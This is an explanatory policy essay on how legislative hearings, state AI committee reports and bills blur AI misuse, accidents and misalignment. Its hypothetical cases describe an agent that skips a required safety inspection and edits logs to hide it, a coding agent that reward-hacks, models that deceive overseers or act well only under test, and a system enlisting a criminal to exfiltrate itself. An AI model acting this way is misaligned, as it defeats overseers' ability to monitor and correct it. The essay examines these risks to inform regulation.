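# How legislators conflate AI misuse, accidents and misalignment in hearings and bills

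## What separates misuse, accidents and misalignment, and why does it matter for law?

Artificial intelligence can cause harm in three broad ways. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause. An accident is harm that neither a person nor the system was aiming for, and it results from error, poor design or use in an unsuitable setting. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developer and its user did not want.

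Legislators have been hearing about such dangers for years. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, reported that governments had held dozens of hearings on AI and adopted nearly 20 national plans within about a year. Lawmakers in the US Congress, the US states, the European Union, Britain and Canada have since moved on to bills, with remedies that include mandatory testing of models, powers to shut a model down, rules on who pays for damage, and export controls. Conflation, which means treating two or more of the risks as one, matters to law mainly because each remedy acts on a particular person or thing, so a remedy for one risk may do nothing about another. An export control can keep a chip away from a foreign buyer, but it does nothing about a model that misreads a sensor at a domestic power company.

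### The source of the harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, offers the scheme that best suits legal questions. It sorts the risks from AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The categories depend on which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than on subjects such as cyberattack or biology, because defending against a hostile person differs a good deal from defending against hostile software. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. A mistake, which is roughly what lawyers and most other people call an accident, has no adversary and happens because the world is too complicated for the system to interpret correctly. A structural risk arises from competition or from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where no single one is at fault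 and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues count something as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent, so their definition excludes a company that builds a tool for making fake nude pictures and the customers who use it for that. The broader definition given at the start includes them and is more useful for legislators.

Misalignment is harder to identify, because Shah and colleagues define it as harm that the system causes "knowingly", and it is far from obvious what software knows. They treat the system as knowing if the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training, where one could in principle find it, rather than in the outside world. For example, a system would not knowingly cause harm by telling a normally funny joke about death to a user who had not mentioned being at a funeral.

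This notion of knowledge is so broad that misalignment covers more than scheming, in which an AI system knowingly deceives the people in charge of it while pursuing another goal. It also covers a loan model that rejects minority applicants because of a statistical bias, which a lawyer would more naturally call a defect. The line between accidents and misalignment therefore depends on the definition, and anyone who counts how often legislators mention each has to say where they draw it. A workable test is whether the system was pursuing a goal, or using means, that the people behind it would have rejected. The biased loan model mostly fails that test, so it belongs with the accidents.

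### Three cases

Three invented cases make the differences easier to see.

In case A, a person with little training in biology asks a model for help in making a pathogen, and gets it. The intent that matters is the person's. The law can already deal with such people. As Shah and colleagues point out, police can intercept an attack, and the threat of prison makes one less appealing. The developer could also have prevented the harm by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests or giving only vetted users access to the riskiest abilities. These safeguards all block access to a dangerous capability, so they are worthwhile only if the model has it. Developers find that out through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Stricter filters also turn away honest biologists, because a model usually cannot distinguish a malicious request from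 an innocent one that looks the same.

In case B, a power company lets a model balance the load on its lines. The model misreads sensor data, overloads a line, and the grid fails. Nobody intended this, so a threat of prison would not have prevented it, though a court might well ask how careful everyone had been. The developer could have tested the model under more conditions. The power company could have declined to give it control, or put a second system, which engineers call a shield, between the model and the switches to check every action before it took effect. Shields are ordinary safety engineering, as is introducing a system in stages, starting where little can go wrong. Shah and colleagues add that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes. In the pathogen case, by contrast, greater capability is the source of the danger. They also think that mistakes are much less likely to cause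 severe harm than misuse or misalignment, with military uses and the development of new technologies as the most likely exceptions.

Case C concerns an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A company tells the agent to cut costs. The agent skips a safety inspection that the rules require and alters the log to hide it. The company wanted lower costs but did not want the agent to do this. If a manager had quietly hoped for it, the case would be closer to misuse. The aim that the system had acquired is what matters. Shah and colleagues describe two ways such aims arise. The developer may have rewarded the wrong thing during training, or the system may have learned a goal that fitted the training examples but differs from the intended one in new situations. In one of their scenarios, a coding agent earns rewards when its changes to a program go live,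 and it learns to get changes accepted instead of writing good code.

The safeguards that work in the other two cases do little here. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because nobody made a harmful request. Testing for errors helps less than it would in the power grid, because a system that deceives its overseers may behave well during tests. Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. The developer tries to train a model without the unwanted aim, which requires people, with help from other AI systems, to judge the model's work accurately. Because that may fail, the developer and the company also treat the agent like an employee they do not trust, with limited access and constant monitoring. In case C, a log that the agent could not edit would probably have been more useful than any filter on what users may ask.

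Shah and colleagues argue that misalignment is a property of the system itself, so examining the model is enough, in principle, to find it. Identifying misuse, mistakes and structural risks also requires looking at who is using the model and where. Legally required pre-release tests could therefore detect the problem in case C, if they were good enough, but still miss the danger to the power grid in case B, much of which came from the decision to connect the model to the switches.

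### Older and rival divisions

Before the DeepMind paper, people who worked on AI policy usually divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this as the prevailing approach in 2019 and argued for adding a structural perspective. Thinking about misuse directs attention to a malicious person's motives and access to the technology, while thinking about accidents directs it to an engineer's competence and caution. In many situations, they argued, changing either set of factors would leave the risk about the same. One of their examples is AI that helps a state find its rival's hidden nuclear missiles. The rival, fearing the loss of its deterrent, might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no system had failed and nobody had misused one.

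Under that older scheme, an accident is any harm from an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, so Cases B and C are both accidents. This simplification was reasonable when the standard example was a self-driving car that misread the road. It is less reasonable for an agent that alters a log, and people who learned the older vocabulary may call both cases accidents without noticing a difference.

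*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, identifies six mechanisms of harm from recorded incidents rather than possible futures. It draws on more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on press reports. Three mechanisms are intentional: harm by design, where the developer builds a system to do harm; misuse, where only the user means harm; and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional. The first is AI failure, such as an Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19 percent of the people in a programme for the disabled. The second is failure of human oversight, where a person who ought to catch an error fails to do so. The third is integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage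 in its setting, such as a Starbucks scheduling program that saved the company money but left its workers with unpredictable hours.

The scheme has no obvious place for misalignment. It classifies incidents by whether a human meant harm, and in case C no human did. The agent would have to go under AI failures, together with the Arkansas algorithm. Hoffmann recommends performance standards and testing protocols for those failures, which are sensible remedies for a miscalculation but weak against concealment. The scheme does describe what the database held, and AI failures were by far the largest group there. Hoffmann linked 89 incidents in a random sample of 200 to them. CSET's earlier framework for policymakers has the same gap. It distinguishes unintentional harm by an AI system, intentional harm by one, and harm done to one.

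Expert bodies also group accidents with misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a chapter on risks from malfunctions, with one part on reliability and another on loss of control. Loss of control here means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, though bills define the term in several ways. The three cases would fall under the four schemes as follows.

| Scheme | Case A: help with a pathogen | Case B: misread sensor data | Case C: hidden rule-breaking |
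|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Mistake | Misalignment |
| Hoffmann | Misuse | AI failure | AI failure, for want of a better place |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunction (reliability) | Malfunction (probably loss of control) |

Everyone agrees on how to classify the pathogen case, but they disagree about the agent with the altered log, so even a well-read legislator could lack a separate term for that second kind of case.

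### Events that belong in two places

Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the laboratory, which would combine misalignment and misuse. They advise handling mixed cases by applying the safeguards for each part.

Theft is a more familiar example. Suppose a criminal group steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A little retraining is often enough to remove the model's safeguards, and the group can then use it for fraud. In Hoffmann's terms, the theft is an attack and the fraud is misuse. If the model also began to do things the thieves had not asked for, the case would involve misalignment as well. Punishing the thieves and requiring better security at the laboratory would both be reasonable responses, and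 they apply to different people.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the choice of legal remedy can depend on which explanation of the crash one accepts. CSET attributes it to the car's AI model, which had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the victim late. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite later investigations, which found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The natural remedy is a better model and more testing on CSET's account, but regulation and liability that change the company's incentives on the other.

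The Uber engineers did not intend to kill anyone, but "accident" sounds too innocent for what they did. Lawyers know this difficulty well, and Hoffmann concedes that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle. *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, raises the same complaint. One participant suggested that negligent disasters fall between accident and misuse and might account for most of the danger. Rohin Shah, first author on the DeepMind paper, replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah's reading is better for legal purposes, because "accident" then describes how the harm came about and leaves open who should be liable for it.

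### Three forms of conflation

Legislators can conflate the risks by merging them in a definition. A catalogue entry in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) merges them in a similar way, grouping mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and system failure under the single heading of dangerous capabilities.

Legislators can also use one risk to argue for a remedy to a different one. For example, a senator could describe the agent in case C and then propose to stop foreign buyers from getting advanced chips.

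Legislators can also leave a risk out. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by AI committees in the US states and found that none gave attention to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

None of these is necessarily a mistake. The catalogue entry merges the risks because the same capability, such as skill at breaking into computers, can do damage through misuse, accident or misalignment, and legislators sometimes have good reasons to prefer a broad category. Merging them causes problems when legislators choose a remedy. Many laws and proposals single out models by the computing power used to train them. Hoffmann objects that in the recorded incidents the risk of harm was only weakly related to a model's capabilities, and that much of the damage came from small systems built for one purpose. A compute threshold makes sense for the pathogen in case A but could easily miss the model in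 case B, which might be quite small.

A remedy for one risk can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants a pathogen. They hold that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. But a statute that required only that models follow instructions faithfully would help with the altered log and could well make case A worse.

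### What a hearing, a report and a bill can show

Evidence of what legislators think comes mostly from three kinds of record, one of which is the record of hearings, where committees question witnesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) distinguishes four types in the US Congress: legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation. All four formally serve to gather information, and the chair has wide latitude in running them. No rule requires a committee to base a bill on what it hears, so a witness may carefully distinguish misuse from misalignment without any effect on the law.

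Park (2021), in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, treats hearings as places where members send political messages as well as gather information. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or their implementation. A hearing on AI's possible harms is about a problem almost by definition, so a senator who conflates deepfakes with rogue machines may be confused, or may be talking to the cameras. Ban, Park and You (2022), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, assembled data on 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. Mclaren, in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, summarises their work as pointing above all to partisan incentives in the choice of witnesses. A risk may therefore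 go unmentioned only because nobody invited a witness who would have raised it.

A committee report is the document that a committee sends to the full chamber along with a bill. Most House reports set out the bill's purpose, the need for it, its cost, the committee's votes and the changes it would make to existing law, according to Hudiburg and Davis's *House Committee Reports* (2022). A report is therefore the best place to look for the link between a danger and a remedy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation*, some judges treat committee reports as stronger evidence of what Congress understood than floor remarks by members who did not sponsor the bill. But the committee's staff write the report, as the Library of Congress notes in its guide to lawmaking, and a member who voted for the bill need not share the report's reasoning.

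A bill's wording determines which harms it would cover if it passed, but it is a much poorer guide to why anyone chose that wording. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff members about how they draft. In the second part of the study, they report that staff repeatedly said personnel and the structure and procedures of Congress drive the details of a text. Manning (2015), in a *Columbia Law Review* essay, argued that even these findings do not remove the old doubt about whether a legislature has a single intention. A definition that merges misuse with misalignment may reflect a sponsor's beliefs or a bargain between two committees, and the wording alone would not show which.

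## Which AI risks do legislatures name, and how often?

Several research teams have taken a fixed list of AI risks and recorded which bills and reports mention each one, because reading every document for its reasoning would take years. In the two largest of these studies, misalignment comes up much less often than misuse or accidents. The counts are far less useful for judging whether legislators confuse the three.

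### Reports by state AI committees

*Regulating AI*, a July 2026 study of AI committees in the US states, used up to 64 Google searches per state. It found committees in 31 states and collected published reports from 18 of them. Most of the reports date from 2023 or 2024.

One researcher then matched every risk in the reports to the AI Risk Repository, an MIT database that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 research documents into 24 categories. A statement counted only if it presented something as a risk, as a warning that personal data might leak does and "Data privacy is important" does not. A passing mention counted as much as a whole chapter. The researchers could compare the share of state reports that mentioned a risk with the share of the research literature that did.

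AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to misalignment, appeared in none of the 18 reports but in 48 percent of the literature. Lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to accidents, appeared in four reports (22 percent) and in 56 percent of the literature. That gap did not count as significant, because the test compared the overall mix of risks and the reports mentioned most risks less often. Malicious actors and misuse, a group of three categories, appeared in 61 percent of the reports and 71 percent of the literature.

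The misuse that worried the committees was mostly everyday misuse such as fraud and disinformation, which they mentioned about as often as researchers did. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, the category that includes the pathogen in case A, came up in 57 percent of the literature but in very few committee reports. The study gives the share of reports as 13 percent in its text and 16 percent in its table. Only the table's figure is possible with 18 reports, because three reports are 16.7 percent, apparently rounded down, and two are 11.1 percent.

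Chance is unlikely to explain why no report was counted as mentioning misalignment. If the committees had mentioned it as often as the literature does, the probability of finding no mention in 18 independent reports would be below one in 100,000. A coding error is more plausible, since one person did the matching and some categories are similar. A sentence about machines escaping human control could have been placed under "loss of human agency and autonomy". But only one report mentioned that risk, so reclassifying it would raise the misalignment count from zero to one.

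The researchers concede that the comparison is also uneven. The literature consists of papers that set out to catalogue AI risks, which will list more of them than a committee studying whether the state should buy chatbots, so 48 percent is a demanding standard. That difference doesn't explain why the committees matched the literature on fraud but never named misalignment. The choice of advisers may partly explain it. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry. Some of the committees, including New Jersey's, reported to a governor rather than a legislature, so the study is only partly about legislators.

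The study's totals for broad groups of risks don't show that no report mentioned misalignment. The repository places misalignment in a group named "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", together with robustness and transparency. Sixty-one percent of the reports mentioned something in that group, the same share as for misuse. The group's total was high because half of all the reports discussed transparency.

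### A thousand documents and one language model

The largest count uses AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which is CSET's collection of laws, bills, regulations and standards that deal directly with AI. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues set out to check more than 950 of its documents against MIT's list of risks. That was too much for a small team to read, so they used a language model. According to CSET, whose staff took part, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest.

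In the current version, the model scores each document from 1 to 3 on every risk. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, without specific measures. A 3 means it describes clear measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), CSET announced an April 2026 update that extended the work to more than 1,000 documents and added labels such as whether a bill had become law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which leads the project, lists the five risks that the most documents cover: security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five with the least coverage are AI welfare, risks from interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power,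 and environmental harm. Accidents are therefore near the top, under robustness, while misuse and misalignment are in neither group.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative rejects its own result for one of the top five risks, governance failure, which means that laws and oversight cannot keep up with AI. The coding rules exclude a document that merely sets up an oversight body, because creating a regulator is different from warning that regulators may fail. The model did not apply this distinction reliably. It tended to find too much coverage wherever it met the language of governance, which makes up most of an archive of laws. The initiative's *AI Governance Map* concludes that the model's understanding of the term is "not correct enough" to support any finding. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, published in September 2026, relies on classifications from the same project,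 so its ranking of governance failure among the four most widely covered risks is best ignored.

The September study is more useful for its detailed figures. It covers 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including some executive orders and agency papers. The table below shows the study's detailed figures beside those for the state committees.

| Category on MIT's list | Closest risk | Research literature | State reports (of 18) | Federal documents (of 684) | Federal documents with detailed measures |
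|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Misuse | 51% | 9 | 130 | 50 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | Misuse | 40% | 8 | 160 | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Misuse | 57% | 3 | 112 | 48 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Accident | 56% | 4 | 261 | 71 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Misalignment | 48% | 0 | 38 | 10 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Any of the three | 25% | 2 | 123 | 40 |
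| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | None exactly | 37% | 3 | 332 | 73 |

The federal figures for fraud and cyberattacks may be swapped, because the study's appendix prints each definition under the other's heading. Either way, at least 160 federal documents mention some form of misuse, more than four times as many as mention misalignment.

The two sets of documents are hard to compare directly because a state report is usually a broad survey that could mention any risk, while a federal document may be a single section on military drones. It is therefore more surprising that the 18 state surveys omit misalignment than that only 6 percent of the federal documents mention it.

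The figure of 38 is uncertain. A check of six documents is weak evidence that a model can classify a thousand reliably, especially for a rare category. If about one document in 18 mentions misalignment, a random sample of six will probably contain no examples, so the reviewers may have had little chance to check how well the model recognised it. Small error rates also matter more when a category is rare. If the model wrongly reported misalignment in 3 percent of the documents that lacked it, those errors would account for about 20 of the 38. The model may also have missed real cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation study is still under way and describes the patterns as indicative.

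Other models might have produced different numbers. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that commercial language models interpret AI legislation differently depending on the model and the prompt. Their instrument scores how strongly policies emphasise five goals. One of these goals, "safety and security", is too broad to separate misuse, accidents and misalignment.

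The archive also mixes laws in force with failed bills. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only 43 percent of the texts written as binding law have taken effect, and 46 percent are defunct. A failed bill by one senator counts as much as a major statute. The archive omits general laws on fraud, negligence or product safety, although they may govern much of what AI companies do. Because it holds documents, it also omits what members and witnesses say aloud. A thematic study of the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings is a better source for that.

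### What Congress enacted

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) leaves out bills that failed and examines 147 AI-related documents enacted from January 2020 to March 2025. These are not 147 separate laws, because a document can be either a whole law or an AI-focused part of a longer one. Many come from the annual defence authorization acts, which Congress treats as must-pass bills. The act signed in December 2025, after the study's period, has 37 sections related to AI.

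Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam used AGORA's own labels, which separate risks from harms in an unusual way. A risk is a characteristic of an AI system, such as bias or lack of transparency, and a harm is a consequence, such as damage to infrastructure. About twice as many of the enactments addressed risks as harms. More proposed government support, meetings of interested parties or new institutions than mentioned either risks or harms. Congress mostly ordered studies, funded research and asked agencies to write plans. It rarely set performance requirements for AI systems.

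The three most common risk labels were security, reliability and safety, in that order. Reliability corresponds fairly well to accidents, but security and safety don't separate misuse, accidents and misalignment at all. As examples of laws about safety, the Emerging Technology Observatory, the part of CSET that runs AGORA, gives provisions to ensure that military systems can operate without GPS and a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI. The GPS provisions guard against system failure and the biological review guards against attackers, but both count equally toward the safety total. The figures can therefore show that Congress worried about safety, but not what it thought would make AI unsafe. They also end before most of the bills of 2025 and 2026, several of which define the danger in much more detail.

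### Do policymakers know more about misuse?

In 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. In it, Carter Musheno writes that policymakers are increasingly aware of misuse and have started to address it, but are less aware of misalignment. He gives no data for this claim, so the counts are a useful way to test it.

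Legislatures name misuse more often than misalignment when misalignment is defined narrowly. Eleven state committee reports mentioned misuse, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. At least four times as many federal documents mentioned misuse as misalignment. About a quarter of the federal documents that mentioned misalignment described detailed measures, compared with roughly two-fifths for each misuse category.

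Musheno's own definition is much wider, however. He calls a system misaligned whenever its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended, and he includes a chatbot that advises someone to walk to a car wash. His scale runs from ordinary errors to lasting hostile aims. By that standard, much of the robustness category counts as misalignment, and robustness appears in 261 federal documents, more than any single type of misuse. His claim would then look doubtful, at least for Congress. Musheno himself warns that people use "misalignment" for behaviours that differ greatly in seriousness. His claim is better read as being about systems that deceive or disobey, which seem to be his main concern, and in that sense it holds up.

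These counts measure how much attention documents give a risk, not whether legislators are aware of it. A legislator who understands misalignment may still leave it out of a bill about deepfakes. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that AI rose from 1.06 percent of substantive speech in 2023 to 1.70 percent in 2026, while the share of that AI debate that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. That leaves little time for risks that few voters have encountered. The federal figures also end in January 2026, before the break-ins by AI systems that came to light that summer, so they may understate what members of Congress know today.

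### Why counting cannot detect conflation

Counting each mention of a risk separately doesn't show how legislators connect risks, so it can miss conflation. The problem is worst when a senator uses one risk to argue for a remedy to a different one, because both risks are counted and the document looks unusually thorough. Definitions that merge risks are also hard to spot when the categories used for counting are merged themselves, such as "dangerous capabilities". Counting is better at revealing omissions, as the state reports show, but only across a whole set of documents, since a single bill on fraud can leave out misalignment without confusing the two.

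Scoring obligations instead of mentions helps only a little, because it separates obligations from talk but doesn't show whether an obligation suits the risk that prompted it. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies from 0 to 3 by what they mandate, and gives aspirational language in a preamble no more than a 1.

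To find that out, a researcher has to code three things together: the risk that the text states, the cause that it gives for that risk, and the remedy that it proposes. Suppose a committee report contained this invented passage:

> Last month an AI system deceived its operators. Terrorists could use such a system to attack our water supply. The bill therefore requires a licence to export advanced chips.

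A simple count would record one mention of AI pursuing its own goals, one mention of cyberattacks and one concrete measure, but coding the three together gives a different result.

| Stated risk | Stated cause | Proposed remedy | Does the remedy act on the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system deceives its operators | The system's own aims (misalignment) | Export licence for chips | No. The operators still have the same system. |
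| An attack on the water supply | Terrorists (misuse) | Export licence for chips | In part. It could stop some buyers abroad, but not an attacker who already has access. |

The passage uses a case of misalignment to support a measure that could, at best, reduce misuse. If the last sentence also required operators to keep logs that the system cannot alter, the passage would mention the same number of risks, but it would include a measure that addresses the deception, and the coding would no longer show a mismatch.

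The method is slower than counting and needs some rules. Coders must be free to write "cause not stated", because many bills never give a cause and coders who guess will overcount or undercount conflation. Two people should code each text independently and publish how often they agreed. They should also judge the whole document, since a remedy may appear many pages after the risk it addresses. This is a difficulty with the state reports, where the researchers found that committees often presented remedies separately from risks. Several reports also used "misuse" without saying what it covered, and one recommended only that the state "enact legal protections against misuse of AI".

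*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) suggests matching measures to the risks they are meant to address as a direction for future work. A mismatch in a table of measures and risks would not prove that a legislator was confused, but it would show which passages to check for an explanation.

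## How did the US Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 treat the three risks?

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The hearings took place during a short period when senators of both parties wanted to regulate AI and company executives encouraged them. By May 2025, the tone in Congress had shifted towards little or no regulation, and executives were asking for that, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025).

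Readers can use the transcripts to trace a danger from the witness's description, through the senator's question, to the remedy they discussed. The senators could tell misuse, accidents and misalignment apart, as Blumenthal once did in a single sentence, but they seldom asked whether each needed its own remedy.

### May 2023

The witnesses on 16 May were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript on the news site Tech Policy Press, includes their opening statements. Altman spoke of "increasingly powerful models" and suggested licences and tests for models above a threshold of capability, but he named no particular danger. Montgomery mentioned bias, misinformation and misuse, and urged Congress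 to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Marcus described both misuse and accidents. He said that criminals would create "counterfeit people" and that a chatbot had already accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist.

Montgomery's approach would suit the misread sensors in case B, because much of the danger there came from connecting a model to the power grid. It fits misalignment badly, because an agent might break rules and hide it during an office task that no regulator would call high-risk.

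Blumenthal then quoted Altman as saying that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman responded by discussing employment, and Montgomery described IBM's training courses. Marcus told the subcommittee that he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that Altman had never said what it was. Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many different ways, and Blumenthal did not ask for an example.

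The exchange moved from Altman's warning about extinction to retraining, and nobody in it discussed how to prevent extinction. Blumenthal had already said that job losses frightened him most, so he was probably raising his own concern rather than misreading Altman's remark.

Hawley's question about elections concerned misuse. He cited a paper which found that a language model trained on a group's media diet could predict the group's survey answers, and he worried that campaigns or foreign governments would use such predictions to influence voters. Marcus pointed out that the systems might also manipulate people without anyone intending it, depending on their training data, and that scientists would need to see the data to find out. Hawley moved on to targeted advertising. His office's press release that day, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), had election integrity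 and company liability in its headline.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, used an accident to argue about misuse. According to Hendrix, she said that she and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, and that it had directed voters to an invented address on Elm Street. She then turned to fake advertisements and Russian interference. Altman answered that OpenAI's model refuses some requests and that the company can detect someone producing such tweets in bulk. Those measures might catch a propagandist, but they would not help an honest election official who asks for one tweet and trusts it. That official needs a more accurate model or a habit of checking, which Altman mentioned only in passing.

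Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, did most to turn the discussion towards licensing. He began with a mother whose child died by suicide because of bullying on a social media app. She could not sue the company because Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He then compared AI with a faulty ladder, whose maker can be sued, and with a nuclear power plant, which nobody may build without a licence. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Altman agreed, and Marcus had already called for a cabinet-level body, but Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators. The bullying is an example of misuse and the faulty ladder is an example of an accident, but Graham never said which of these the licence was meant to address, or what a company would have to prove to get one.

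Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, came closer to discussing misalignment. He asked whether developers should give a model guiding principles, a method called constitutional AI, instead of training it to avoid every kind of harmful content. Altman said that giving models values at the outset was extremely important. Coons then said that China wanted its AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens democracy. That is a different problem from misalignment, because a model could follow the party's values perfectly and be well aligned in the technical sense.

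John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might "intentionally or unintentionally" use AI to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. His wording separated misuse from accidents, but he wanted the same reforms to deal with both. Montgomery proposed disclosing training data and assessing the impact of high-risk uses, which would do little to stop someone who meant to kill. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. That could help with both risks if reviewers checked for misuse as well as accidents.

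### July 2023

The witnesses on 25 July said much more about misalignment. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows three quite different ways of dividing the risks.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sorted AI risks by time frame. He said that bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present, misuse of AI for science and engineering would come next, and truly autonomous models might threaten humanity later. He spoke mainly about biological weapons. Anthropic and outside experts had studied the matter for six months and found that AI tools could supply some of the missing steps in making such weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that the tools might supply all the missing steps within two or three years.

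Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, distinguished severe harms that people cause deliberately from those that arise when an AI system develops strategies "misaligned with our values and norms". He listed four things governments could act on: who has access to a system, how well it is aligned, how intellectually powerful it is, and what it can affect. This list is more useful to a legislator than Amodei's, because each item suggests a remedy. Limiting access works mainly against misuse, while limiting what a system can affect would help with all three risks.

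Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, focused on control. He said that systems pursue the objective their designers wrote down, which may not be what the designers wanted. His example was social media algorithms that were trained to maximise clicks and learned to do it by manipulating people. His proposals included a kill switch and compulsory recall of systems that broke certain rules.

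In the first round of questions, no senator asked about biological weapons or about keeping control of AI systems, the two dangers that the witnesses had stressed most. Blumenthal asked first about the 2024 election, and the witnesses talked about watermarks, labels and verified social media accounts. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic. Klobuchar asked about faked recordings and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and musicians' pay. These were reasonable subjects, and the witnesses had raised some of them.

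In the second round, Blumenthal returned to the three risks, and within a few sentences he merged them and then separated them. He said that the witnesses had described superhuman AI in terms of its "biologic effects", and in his own account the machine might "on its own, develop a pandemic virus" or decide to contaminate Washington's water supply. Amodei's testimony had been about people using AI to make weapons. Blumenthal left the people out, and so treated evidence of misuse as evidence of misalignment. He then correctly distinguished misuse, accidents and misalignment when he asked for a single body to research countermeasures to all three, whether the trouble came from "malign actors or mistakes by AI or malign operation of AI itself".

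There is a decent case for that, since a single agency could run a separate programme for each risk. Amodei replied that being able to measure the danger was critical for both biological weapons and autonomous models, because regulation would otherwise be "a rubber stamp". Later he said that misinformation, biological risks and autonomous replication could each have their own tests. But no senator asked which tests, or what the agency should do about a danger that nobody yet knew how to test for.

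The witnesses sometimes merged the risks too. Russell proposed a computer that would not run any program without proof that the program was safe. He introduced the idea with the words "on rogue AI, right, the bad actors", as if rogue AI and bad actors were the same. Merging them did no harm here, because such a computer would block dangerous code whether a criminal or an AI system had written it.

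The recall rule that Russell described to the Senate Judiciary Committee is similarly broad. It would depend on what a system did, such as defaming someone or helping terrorists build a weapon, so a regulator could enforce it without first deciding whether the cause was misuse, an accident or misalignment. Under the rule, a company could not sell a recalled system until it had shown that the fault would never recur, so it would have to pay for research into how the system worked. Russell estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build human-level AI, far more than any government agency could match, and he wanted the rule to direct some of it towards safety.

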